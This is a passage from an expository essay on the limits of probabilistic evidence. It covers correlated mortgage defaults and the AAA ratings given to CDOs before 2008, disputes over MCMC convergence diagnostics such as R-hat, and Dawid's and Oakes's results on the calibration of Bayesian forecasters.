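Bankers in the early 2000s multiplied probabilities in the same way as with the laser scanner and the camera. They bundled home loans into pools and sold claims on the pools as bonds. Some of these bonds would lose money only if a great many borrowers defaulted together, which would almost never happen if defaults were close to independent. Rating agencies, which grade bonds by their likelihood of default, gave many of them the top grade, AAA. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, report that by mid-2007 the United States had 37,000 top-rated issues built in this way from loans or other debts. About 60% of such products worldwide had a AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

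### Pools and slices

If every investor in a pool of loans holds an equal share, the shares are no safer than the average loan. Bankers therefore divided the claims on a pool into ranked slices, called tranches. The lowest slice absorbs the first losses, and a higher slice loses money only after the slices below it have lost all their value.

Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds that each promise $1 and default 10% of the time. The junior slice pays $1 only if neither bond defaults, while the senior slice pays $1 unless both do. If defaults are independent, the senior slice fails only 1% of the time. With three bonds, the top slice fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two thirds of the money is in slices safer than any of the bonds. But if the bonds always default together, every slice fails 10% of the time, just like a single bond.

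The rating of a slice therefore depends on how often defaults coincide. The agencies had little experience with that question, because they had built their business on grading one company at a time.

### One hundred loans in one housing market

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of defaulting this year, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of exactly k defaults is C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans from 100. Summing this from k = 21 to k = 100 gives the slice about a 1 in 48 million chance of losing money.

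Now suppose that house prices fall across the country in one year out of 20, and that each fall raises every loan's chance of default to 30%. In those years about 30 loans default, and the chance of more than 20 defaults is 98.4%. The slice's overall chance of a loss is therefore 0.05 × 0.984, or 4.9%. The calculation that assumed independent defaults was too low by a factor of more than two million.

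The price falls also raise the average default chance from 5% to 6.25%, but this explains very little of the difference. With 100 independent loans that each had a 6.25% chance of default, the top slice would lose money about once in 1.2 million years. A bigger pool doesn't protect the top slice when prices fall. With 10,000 loans and a top slice that loses money after 2,000 defaults, individual bad luck averages out almost completely, but the slice still loses money in every year when prices fall.

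This also means the losses come at the worst time. Coval and colleagues compare these slices with catastrophe bonds, which default after an earthquake or a hurricane. An investor in catastrophe bonds can spread money over unrelated disasters, but a fall in house prices large enough to cause losses on one top slice will probably cause losses on most of the others.

### Millions of loans and thirty years

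Recent American data covered millions of loans but hardly any nationwide fall in house prices. In the example, an analyst who studies a million loans through ten years without a price fall has ten million yearly observations of loans but only ten of whether prices fall, and there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a fall. During those years, the default rate stays very close to 5% and the loans default independently of one another, so all the data seem to support the independent model.

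A very large pool with a default rate of 5% in 19 years out of 20 and 30% in the other has a variance of 0.0030 in its annual default rate. A pool of 20 independent loans with the same average default rate has almost the same variance. A year of data on a million such loans therefore gives about as much information about the long-run default rate as a year of data on 20 independent ones.

Counting years would have given a much more cautious estimate. One national house price index goes back to 1975. If the 30 years to 2005 count as 30 trials without a national fall, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 32 chance of a fall in the next year, with a 95% upper bound of almost 10%. The rating agency Fitch put the historical default rate for AAA bonds at 0.02% a year. Even 30 trials is too many, because house prices in one year depend heavily on prices the year before.

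The record was even shorter for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor or limited credit histories. Coval and colleagues note that subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22% of all new mortgages. Most of the subprime loans in the data had therefore existed only in a good market.

The rating agencies' standard tools allowed for some correlation between loan defaults, using versions of a method called a copula. In the usual version, the model gives each loan a random score drawn from a bell curve, and the loan defaults if its score is below a threshold. The scores are correlated, so loans tend to do badly together. In a very large pool of loans that each have a 5% chance of default, a correlation of 0.05 between the scores implies a chance of about 1 in 9,000 that more than a fifth of the loans default. Raising the correlation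 to 0.10 increases that chance to about 1 in 270.

The result therefore depends on the correlation, which is very hard to estimate in calm conditions. In the example with 100 loans, an analyst with data only from years without a price fall would estimate it at zero.

### What happened to the top slices

The worst losses came from securities that bankers had pooled and sliced twice. They took middle slices, mostly rated BBB, from 90 to 100 mortgage pools, put them into a new pool and sliced that. The resulting securities were a type of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and their top slices also received AAA ratings.

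Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) report in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that investors lost money on about 90% of the AAA slices of mortgage CDOs from 2006. They lost money on fewer than 10% of that year's AAA bonds that came directly from mortgage pools, even though 70% of the subprime loans in some pools ended in foreclosure. Fitch's model for rating CDOs used a ten-year default probability of 0.19% for AAA bonds, or about two in 1,000, based on historical data.

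Extending the 100-loan example shows why the second round was so much worse. Suppose each pool also has a middle slice that absorbs the losses from the 13th through the 20th default, and a banker combines the middle slices of 100 such pools. The new top slice loses money only if more than 20 middle slices fail. If all the loans are independent, each middle slice has a 1 in 680 chance of losing anything, and the chance that more than 20 do so is less than 1 in 10^38.

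In a year when prices fall, however, each middle slice has a 99% chance of losing everything. The original top slices then lose about an eighth of their value, if lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans, while the new top slice loses almost all of its value. The second round of pooling adds no protection against a price fall, because the same fall affects every slice in the new pool.

Comparing 0.19% with 90% exaggerates how far off the probability was. The CDO slices failed together, so their failures were closer to one event than to hundreds of separate ones. The AAA figure was too low by a factor of about 26 if the true chance of a severe national price fall over the life of the securities was 5%, and by a factor of about 100 if it was 20%.

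### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how accurate the inputs to such ratings had to be. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and assumed that investors recovered half the value of a bond that defaulted. Defaults had a correlation of 0.20 within a pool and were independent across pools. The middle slice of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value. It had a default probability of 2.07%, which gave it the lowest investment-grade rating.

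They then pooled the 40 middle slices and cut the new pool at the same points. Its middle slice had almost no chance of default, which qualified it for a AAA rating. But when they raised the bonds' chance of default from 5% to 7.5%, that slice dropped to the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and fell below the lowest rating. Raising the correlation within pools from 0.20 to 0.40, without changing the bonds' chance of default, lowered the slice from AAA to B, well below investment grade.

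Doubling the bonds' chance of default affected the top slices of the original pools much less. It reduced the slices' expected payoff by only 0.01%, although it lowered their rating to the A range. This is consistent with what happened to the two kinds of AAA security from 2006.

The simulation made the second round of pooling look safer than it was in practice, because it kept the 40 pools independent. American mortgage pools shared a national housing market, and many also held loans from the same places and years.

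A conference call in March 2007 gave some idea of how narrow Fitch's model was. An investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked what drove the ratings. According to the firm's chief executive, whose account Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch's staff said the ratings depended on credit scores and on house prices rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long and would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% or 2%. When asked how high up the ratings a 2% fall would cause damage, they said it might reach the AA or AAA slices.

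### When lenders respond to the model

Mortgage lenders could see what the models measured and had a financial incentive to change how they lent, whereas managers' trust in an O-ring does not make it erode faster.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied subprime loans that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and that banks turned into securities (*The failure of models that predict failure*). Investors judged these loans by a few reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. A lender that keeps a loan also wants to know things that are harder to report, such as how secure the borrower's job is and whether any large expenses are coming up (University of Michigan, *Subprime mortgage crisis*). As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to find out these things.

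Suppose that half the applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and a 2% chance of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 10% chance. A lender that keeps its loans asks about jobs and turns away three quarters of the insecure applicants. Its loans default 3.6% of the time, and a model fitted to them predicts 3.6% for that score. Once the lender can sell every loan at a price that depends only on the score, it stops asking about jobs and lends to everyone, and 6% of the loans default. The scores are still accurate, but borrowers with that score are now riskier on average because the lender no longer screens them. More data from the earlier period would make the analyst more confident in the 3.6% estimate without correcting it.

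Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that statistical relationships can break down when people change their behaviour in response to a policy. As they expected, Rajan and colleagues found that the interest rates lenders set came to depend only on the information lenders reported to investors, and became worse at predicting defaults. A model fitted to loans from years when lenders sold few of them underestimated later defaults, especially among borrowers whose unreported circumstances mattered most.

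Early CDOs mixed mortgage slices with slices of car loans and credit card debt. Foote and colleagues recount that when some of these CDOs did badly in the early 2000s, the industry blamed the assets that were not mortgages and filled new CDOs mostly with subprime mortgage slices. Mortgages looked safe because they had not yet been through a nationwide fall in house prices, so choosing assets by their recent record concentrated the CDOs in a single risk.

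Worse lending explains only part of the disaster. Foote and colleagues show that only about 10% of borrowers who took out loans in 2005 with little or no proof of income were in serious trouble two years later. Failure rates then rose at about the same time for several different kinds of risky loan, which suggests a common cause. While house prices were rising, a borrower who ran out of money could sell the house and repay the loan, so careless lending produced few losses until prices fell.

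### Analysts who had the right numbers

Foote and colleagues argue that investors understood subprime loans. Their best evidence is an August 2005 report by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The analysts predicted the losses on a pool of new subprime loans for several paths of house prices, and gave each path a probability.

| House prices | Probability in the report | Predicted loss on the pool |
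|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios with steady growth | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| No growth ("pessimistic") | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall of 5% a year ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices fell further than in the "meltdown" scenario, and by 2012 the forecast loss on similar loans was about 22%. The analysts had understood well what a fall in prices would do. On this account, investors bought the bonds because they thought a fall was unlikely, and their decisions made sense given that belief.

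A 5% chance is not an absurd estimate, and one fall in prices does not prove it wrong, but the rest of the forecast was harder to defend. It gave a combined probability of 30% to its two most favourable scenarios, in which house prices rose by at least 8% a year. But according to the economist Robert Shiller, real prices had risen by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004.

But optimism about house prices cannot explain the AAA ratings on the CDOs, because even someone who accepted every number in Lehman's optimistic forecast should have rejected those ratings. The report gave its "meltdown" scenario a 5% probability, and in that scenario it expected massive losses on all but the highest-rated slices of subprime pools. A CDO made of BBB slices would then be nearly worthless, so its top slice had at least a 5% chance of failing, which is 26 times the 0.19% in Fitch's model.

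Foote and colleagues trace this contradiction to the way banks organised the work. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans, so they could examine what would happen to each borrower if house prices fell, even though prices had not fallen in their data. CDO analysts worked separately and did not model the loans. They used past market data, including the price of insurance against default, to estimate how often BBB slices would fail together, and those data included no national fall in house prices. At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB slices of subprime pools, while the bank went on creating and buying CDOs made of them.

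Fees may explain why nobody resolved the contradiction. The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, and Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products in 2006. In a message regulators later found, an analyst at a rating agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, names the agencies' conflict of interest as a significant cause of the inaccurate ratings.

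Statistical evidence also indicates that the agencies departed from their own models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 and found that the AAA slices were on average 12.1% larger than a rating agency's model implied. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later did worse. If the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA slices would have averaged a BBB rating. On Fitch's scale, BBB bonds have a 3.74% chance of defaulting within ten years, which is about 20 times the AAA figure and close to Lehman's 5%.

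Issuers also paid for the ratings of the original mortgage bonds, yet investors lost money on few of the AAA ones, which is evidence against the fee explanation, though the agencies later downgraded to junk most of the AAA subprime bonds issued in 2006 and 2007. People inside the industry also lost heavily. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans, and executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into funds that failed. These losses are hard to reconcile with a deliberate fraud on outsiders, but they fit the idea that fees discouraged people from looking closely at something they already believed.

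Foote and colleagues also argue that selling loans to investors did not cause the crisis, partly because American lenders had done so for decades without much trouble. This argument is weaker, because those decades included no national fall in house prices as large as the one that began in 2006, so they are no evidence of how the practice works in such a fall.

### Evidence from other places and times

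To rate a mortgage CDO soundly, an agency needed to know how many borrowers default when house prices fall and how often prices fall across the whole country. It could not get either number from the recent national record.

Regional data were a good source for predicting loan losses. Analysts at JPMorgan compared losses on subprime loans from 2003 across American metropolitan areas, and Foote and colleagues call the resulting predictions "remarkably accurate". Analysts could also learn from local busts, such as those in Texas in the 1980s and southern California in the early 1990s, what happens to borrowers who owe more than their house is worth. But local busts were a poor guide to how often a national pool would fail. A bust in one state does little damage to a pool with loans from all over the country, so a history of local busts makes geographic spread look like better protection than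 it is.

Analysts had to look further back or abroad for the second number. American house prices had fallen nationally during the Depression of the 1930s. Mortgages then were usually shorter and required larger deposits, so default rates from that time are a poor guide to subprime loans. But the episode proves that prices can fall everywhere at once. Prices had also fallen nationally in Britain, Sweden and Finland in the early 1990s, and in Japan for more than a decade after 1991.

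Data from other countries are especially useful because each country has its own history of house prices. If the chance of a national fall in house prices is 1 in 20 each year, one country has a 21% chance of going 30 years without a fall. The chance that ten countries with independent housing markets would all do so is about one in five million. Real housing markets share interest rates and recessions, so ten countries provide fewer than ten independent tests, but still far more evidence than another million American loans would.

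Some investors did use the longer record. The hedge fund manager John Paulson and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had never traded mortgages. They noticed that house prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000, and then by more than 7% a year for five years. They concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend. The two growth rates alone imply a fall of only about a quarter, but even that would have ruined the CDOs. Paulson's bets against subprime securities made $15 billion.

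Coval and colleagues recommend that agencies treat default rates and correlations as uncertain and average over the plausible values, which would leave far fewer securities with a AAA rating. This would help only if the plausible values allowed for a national fall in house prices. Economists at the time disagreed about whether prices were too high, and they had no theory that could predict when prices would fall. But rejecting the ratings did not require predicting the fall, because a AAA rating on a mortgage CDO was wrong if the chance of a severe national fall within ten years was even 1%.

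## Computer simulations that follow a single random path

American house prices provided a single history that nobody could rerun. Statisticians face a similar problem with simulations that explore a space of possibilities along one random path. But they can rerun these simulations, and they already know the right answer to some test problems, so they can measure how wrong a convincing run is. They have argued since the early 1990s about how to check such a run.

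The method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. Suppose a model has 1,000 unknown quantities, and a formula gives the relative probability of any combination of their values. Even if each quantity could take only ten values, there would be 10^1,000 combinations, far too many to add up. An MCMC program starts at one combination and proposes a small random change. If the new combination is more probable, the program moves there. If it is a third as probable, the program moves there with probability one third and otherwise stays put. After thousands or millions of steps, the share of steps spent in a region is an estimate of that region's probability.

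Researchers at Los Alamos published the method in 1953, after using it to simulate a liquid in equilibrium with its vapour. Geyer writes in *Introduction to MCMC* that few statisticians knew of it until after 1990, when they realised that it made most Bayesian calculations possible.

If the program can eventually reach every region from any other, these shares approach the true probabilities as the run goes on. Users can rarely work out from the theory how long that will take. Any region the program has not yet entered gets an estimated probability of zero, however probable it really is.

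A run is a single trajectory, so it also contains less information than its length suggests. In one of Geyer's examples, each value is 0.99 times the last plus random noise, and 10,000 steps give only about as much information as 50 independent draws. Statisticians can estimate this loss from the run and allow for it, but the correction is valid only if the run has already visited every important region.

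### Two runs on a lattice

Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, tested the method on the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. They used a square lattice of 100 by 100 sites, each pointing up or down, with neighbours tending to agree. The lattice has 2^10,000 possible arrangements, or about 10^3,010. They wanted to know the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if all sites point the same way and about 0 if each points up or down at random. Theoretical calculations had already shown that its distribution is close to a bell curve, with a mean of nearly 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.01.

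They used a Gibbs sampler, a type of MCMC that visits the sites in turn and redraws each at random, with odds that depend on its neighbours. At the interaction strength they chose, a site whose four neighbours all point up has a 98% chance of pointing up. Each step redraws all 10,000 sites.

The first run started from a random arrangement, with a correlation near 0. On a graph of its first 500 steps, the correlation seems to level off after about 300. The graph of all 2,000 steps shows that it was still changing then, and that it seems to level off only after about 1,000. The second run started with a correlation of 1 and also seemed to settle, but at a higher value. The true distribution has a single narrow peak, so the two runs could not both be right. Yet neither run showed any sign that it had not settled, so a statistician with only one of them would have reported a precise but misleading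 answer.

Gelman and Rubin mention a simpler case in which a simulation can mislead, a space with two chambers and a very low chance of passing between them. They found the lattice more disturbing because it has no such obstacle for the quantity they measured, and the program just moves through the space very slowly. Neighbouring sites in such a lattice soon form patches that point the same way, and the borders between patches can take a very long time to disappear. Gelman and Rubin thought many ordinary statistical problems might behave similarly.

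### Comparing variation within and between runs

Their remedy was to start several runs from widely scattered points and check whether the runs end up in the same place. The starting points should be more spread out than the distribution the statistician is trying to learn about. After discarding the first half of each run, the statistician has m runs of n steps each. W is the average variance within the runs, and B/n is the variance between the m run averages. In the version of the formula that most software now uses, the comparison is

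R̂ = √( [ (n − 1)/n × W + B/n ] / W ).

Statisticians call this number R-hat. If every run has covered the whole space and no longer depends on its starting point, B/n becomes tiny compared with W as the runs get longer, and R-hat falls towards 1.

Suppose two long runs each have a variance of 1, and their averages are 0 and 5. Both averages are 2.5 away from the overall average, so B/n is (2.5² + 2.5²)/(2 − 1), or 12.5. R-hat is then √13.5, or about 3.7, a clear warning. But if both runs stay in the region around 0, B/n is close to 0 and R-hat is about 1, whether or not there is another region around 5.

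*Revisiting the Gelman–Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2021) describes five runs that fail in this way. Half of the distribution's probability lies in a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 2, and the other half in a narrower one around 10. Vats and Knudson started all five runs in the first curve and let the program take only small steps. After 4,100 steps, R-hat fell below 1.001625, a cutoff chosen to guarantee a precise estimate of the mean. If the runs had covered the whole distribution, that cutoff would have meant a margin of error of about 5% of the distribution's standard deviation.

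A user who trusted the result would put the mean at 0, give or take about 0.07, when it is actually 5. They would also put the chance of a value above 5 at about 1 in 5,000, when it is 50%, or 2,500 times higher. Larger steps let the program cross between the curves easily, although 2 of 500 single runs still failed to cross. But a user who did not know about the second curve would have had no reason to try larger steps.

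### The case for one long run

In *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Geyer (1992) opposed checking a simulation by comparing several runs. He argued that runs that are too short are useless and that a single run is enough if it is long enough. He granted that completely different results from several runs prove that they were too short. But he thought that "no comfort should be taken" from their agreement, since runs that are all too short can agree on a wrong answer.

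Geyer later named the underlying problem pseudo-convergence. It occurs when a program would need much longer than the whole run to pass between two parts of a space. The run then seems to have settled, but it has settled only on the probabilities within the part where it started. Geyer avoids blaming this on multiple peaks, because a program can cross easily between peaks if the valley between them is shallow, and some of the most alarming cases occur in spaces where peaks are hard to define.

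Starting runs from scattered points exposes pseudo-convergence only if at least one run starts in, or soon reaches, each region where a run could get stuck. A user who knows nothing about the space cannot ensure this. Geyer calls comparing the runs "worse than useless" then, because it makes people confident in results that may be completely wrong. He also objected that Gelman and Rubin's method relied on a good choice of starting points, and that anyone who could choose them that well would do better with other methods.

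Short runs also use up computing time that could go into a long one. Geyer writes that people who work on complicated problems describe simulations that seemed to have settled, but after weeks entered a new part of the space, and the results changed radically. Someone who needed hundreds of runs could not have let each one go on for weeks. Geyer recommends running a simulation at least overnight and, half jokingly, from the day a paper goes to a journal until the referees' reports arrive.

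A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a program moves one unit left or right at random at each step, and an important region begins 500 units from the only starting point anyone has thought of. A run of a million steps has a 62% chance of reaching it. A hundred runs of 10,000 steps take the same computing time, but together they have only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of getting there. The long run's advantage disappears if one of the hundred runs starts inside the region, so the better plan depends on what the user knows about where to start.

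### The witch's hat

Geyer illustrates false agreement with a distribution he credits to N. Polson, which is shaped like a witch's hat, with a broad flat brim and a sharp peak. A Gibbs sampler that changes one coordinate at a time can move from the brim to the peak only when all the other coordinates line up with the peak. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

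Suppose the hat has ten dimensions, each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the peak covers the middle tenth of each range and contains half of the total probability. From the brim, the program can enter the peak only when nine coordinates are in their middle tenths, which happens about once in a billion updates. If a statistician starts 100 runs at random points and makes 10,000 updates in each, the chance that all of them miss the peak is 99.9%. If they do, R-hat will be about 1 and the estimated probability of the peak will be zero.

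One long run of a million updates would almost certainly miss the peak too. A run of ten billion updates would pass between brim and peak about ten times and roughly estimate their shares, but nobody could tell from the first million updates that a run of that length is needed.

Geyer's own work shows the same weakness. Gelman and Rubin had dismissed a warning that their method gave for an example in a related paper. Geyer thought the warning was probably false but the dismissal poorly justified, and he cited a run of a million steps that showed no sign of a second peak. Just before publication, he discovered that his simulation of the example had used the wrong prior, a mistake he reported in a note at the end of his article. With that prior, the relative probabilities add up to infinity, so the run had no correct distribution to settle on. The million steps showed no sign of this, and the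 results looked very much like those for the correct prior. A run that started from an extremely small value of one variance did reveal the problem, but Geyer conceded that a different starting point might not have done so unless someone was looking for trouble near zero.

### Why output alone is not enough

Geyer describes many users as having a "black box". They know that the program has the right long-run distribution, but they know nothing useful about how it moves or what the distribution looks like, except what they see in the output. He argues that no diagnostic can protect these users, because a run that has covered the whole space can look exactly like a run that has covered one part of a larger space. Any test that uses only the output then gives the same result for both.

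The theorems behind diagnostics usually show that a simulation that has settled will probably pass. But users need a guarantee that a simulation stuck in one part of the space will probably fail. According to Geyer, the theorems that provide this guarantee depend on conditions that nobody can verify.

He makes one exception, for perfect sampling. In its best-known form, a program runs copies of the simulation from every possible starting point, using the same random numbers for all of them. It restarts them from earlier and earlier simulated times until all the copies have merged by the present. Their shared state then doesn't depend on where they started, so it is an exact draw from the right distribution. For a lattice like Gelman and Rubin's, the program needs only two copies, one starting with every site up and one with every site down, because all the others stay between them.

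Perfect sampling is slow, and Geyer thinks it is most useful when it fails to finish, because the user then learns that ordinary runs of the same simulation would be useless too. It also can't help a user whose simulation is a black box, because someone has to prove facts about how the simulation moves, such as that every other copy stays between the two extreme ones.

### Current practice

Most users have followed Gelman and Rubin, and popular programs such as Stan and PyMC report versions of R-hat. Disagreement between runs often exposes mistakes, and Gelman wrote in *A centipede many times over* (2010) that he had seen this happen a great many times.

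He put the dispute down partly to the problems each side works on. Geyer worked on large, complex models in genetics, in which a simulation can easily get stuck somewhere unreasonable. Gelman worked on smaller models in social science, where a researcher would probably notice ending up far from a sensible answer. This explanation is fair, but it means the method is safest for people who already know roughly what the answer should look like.

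For years, statisticians usually advised accepting an R-hat below 1.1. Vats and Knudson sampled 100 papers from 2017 that cited the method, and 43 of them used that cutoff. They show that a cutoff of 1.1 corresponds to only about five independent draws per run. The cutoff of 1.01 that is now common advice corresponds to about 50.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, also found serious flaws in the traditional formula. It can miss differences between runs that have different variances. If two runs both average 0 but have variances of 1 and 100, B/n is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1, which wrongly suggests that the runs are similar. The formula can also fail when extreme values are common. Their replacement fixes both problems by comparing the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves, but it cannot detect a region that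 no run has visited.

Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, recommend at least three runs from different starting points, and note that a modern laptop can handle four or eight at once. They acknowledge that all the runs may agree and still be wrong. If four runs with independently chosen starting points all end up in the same region, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on the share of starting points that could lead elsewhere. With eight runs the limit is 31%, and making each run longer does not change it unless the longer runs begin to cross between regions. Graphics processors now make a thousand runs practical, which would lower the limit to 0.3% if all of them agreed. But the limit applies only to the share of starting points that lead to another region, not to how much probability that region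 contains. In the ten-dimensional witch's hat, the peak covers one ten-billionth of the space but contains half of the probability.

Margossian and Gelman also warn that fear of undiscovered regions can justify endless computing, which might be better used to improve the model. They estimated how long pupils at a British boarding school took to recover from influenza. Five analyses with 4,000 draws each gave a median of 1.85 days, while five with 40 draws each gave medians between 1.79 and 1.86, which are just as useful to a doctor. However, R-hat in the small analyses ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, and three of the five failed the 1.01 test, so showing that the estimate was good took much more computing than getting it.

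Waiting for agreement can distort the results. In *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics* (1997), Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal show that if a user stops when two independent batches of output give nearly the same average, and then keeps one of them, the probability of each average is roughly squared and rescaled. Suppose 80% of batches show some common behaviour and 20% show a rarer one. Two batches agree on the common behaviour 64% of the time and on the rarer one 4% of the time, so the rarer behaviour makes up only 4/68, or about 6%, of the results the user keeps. Cowles and colleagues advise using trial runs to decide how much of the beginning of a run to discard, then basing the results on a fresh run.

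Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, calculate R-hat for every pair of runs and link the pairs that agree. If eight runs form two separate groups, there are probably two regions, whereas a single R-hat for all eight would show only that something was wrong. But Gu and colleagues note that if all eight are linked, the runs may have explored every region or only one.

Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, proved that adding more tests cannot remove this ambiguity. His theorem covers tests that compare averages over a simulation with the averages the true distribution would give. For any finite list of such tests, some simulation with the right long-run distribution can pass every test at every finite time and still be wrong, because a finite list of averages does not determine a distribution. For example, a variable that is equally likely to be −1 or 1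 has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve.

This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary simulations fail. Matsui Smola also shows how, if a user can assume limits on the possible kinds of error, additional tests reduce the largest error that could go undetected. But the user can't get those limits from the test results.

### Knowledge from outside the run

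Gelman agreed with Geyer that users "can almost never be sure" that their simulations have settled. Both sides' remedies depend on knowledge that the run does not provide. Gelman and Rubin's starting points must be more spread out than the true distribution, so the user needs some idea of how far that distribution extends. Margossian and Gelman suggest drawing the starting points from the prior, which is usually broader than the posterior when the data are informative. This works well if the prior is sensible and the draws reach every important region, but a few draws may miss some.

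Geyer accepted that neither one long run nor many short ones could establish how long a run needs to be. He thought guarantees could come only from theory, or from a series of simulations that starts with one known to move quickly among its possible states and approaches the real problem through small changes. On the magnetic lattice, a user could start with no attraction between neighbours, so that each step produces a new arrangement unrelated to the last, and then gradually strengthen the attraction. At each stage, they would compare the results with those from earlier stages and lengthen the runs if necessary.

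Gelman also recommends comparing the results with those from simpler models, and generating artificial data from chosen true values to see whether the program recovers them. These checks can expose a faulty program or an implausible result, but a program that succeeds on artificial data may still miss some regions when the real data produce a differently shaped distribution.

For the lattice, the outside knowledge came from theoretical calculations of the correlation between neighbours. Most people who use MCMC do so because they have no such calculations.

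## A Bayesian reasoner's confidence in its own calibration

Even a simulation that has escaped pseudo-convergence only computes what a prior and a model imply. A hypothetical reasoner could calculate every posterior exactly, without simulations, and never forget anything. They would also be coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the usual laws and never lead them to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Any overconfidence that remains must come from their starting assumptions. Such a reasoner has to be certain, before seeing any data, that their forecasts will match the frequencies of events in the long run, whether their prior is good or bad.

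### Why coherent forecasters trust themselves

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who states each evening the probability of rain the next day and then finds out whether it rained. The forecaster starts with one prior over all possible histories of the weather and derives every forecast from it by Bayes' rule. A critic picks days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available the evening before, such as choosing all days with a forecast near 30% or all days that follow a wet one. Let p be the share of the chosen days on which it rained, and f the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the critic keeps choosing days forever, the forecaster's own prior assigns probability 1 to the difference between p and f shrinking to zero.

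The proof starts from the daily error, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. With a forecast of 30%, the error is 0.7 with probability 30% and −0.3 with probability 70%, so the forecaster expects it to be zero on average. This holds every day, whatever happened before, because each forecast already takes the past into account. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and errors on different days are uncorrelated, so the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). For 10,000 chosen days, that is half a percentage point. To show that the average is certain to tend to zero, and not just likely to be small, Dawid divides the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. The variances of these terms add up to no more than 0.42, however many days the critic chooses, and the result then follows from standard theorems.

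This argument uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, not the actual weather. In a comment on the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. That person is coherent, and Dawid's theorem applies to them, but Kadane expected one of their forecasts to fail before many days had passed.

The theorem depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, forecasters who regard a set of events as interchangeable expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. Someone who takes a long quiz without seeing the answers can coherently give each of their guesses a 30% chance of being right, while suspecting that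 either 20% or 40% of them will be right. If they saw the answer after each guess, the results would soon favour one of these figures, and their later forecasts would move towards it.

A coherent forecaster therefore cannot recalibrate in response to a bad record. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures are above their medians. Under the forecaster's prior, the probability of at least 80 being above was less than one in a billion. But by definition the forecaster still gives the next temperature an even chance of exceeding its median, and shifting that median because of the bad record would mean abandoning the prior.

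Dawid found this hard to accept, since few real forecasters are perfectly calibrated and no sensible forecaster is sure of being so. He concluded that forecasters should treat their priors as a hospital would treat a diagnostic program, using them while they seem to work and replacing them when predictions and results conflict. He admitted that this is incoherent and that the replacement isn't guaranteed to forecast better.

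Kadane defended the forecaster's certainty. To write down a complete prior, the forecaster would have to specify in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery, which no human can do. If they could, he thought, they could reasonably expect to learn everything learnable in the infinite long run, and no finite series of bad forecasts can contradict a claim about an infinite one. On this defense the theorem still holds, but the forecaster's certainty does not apply to any record short enough for a person to observe.

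Calibration is also a weaker test than it sounds, because a forecaster with wrong assumptions can pass it. Dawid considers a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule. In the two-regime example, this forecaster's predictions would eventually settle near the true long-run failure rate of 5%. They would be calibrated over all steps, even though the forecaster wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. A critic who checked only the steps immediately after a failure would catch the mistake, because about 10% of those steps fail. But the first thousand steps contain no failures, so the critic would have no such steps to check yet.

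### Sequences that defeat the forecaster

Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. For any forecaster, there could be a climate that reacts to the forecasts. When the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast, so a forecast of 30% brings rain 80% of the time. When the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast, so a forecast of 90% brings rain 10% of the time. No forecast equals the resulting chance of rain, so every figure the forecaster keeps using is miscalibrated.

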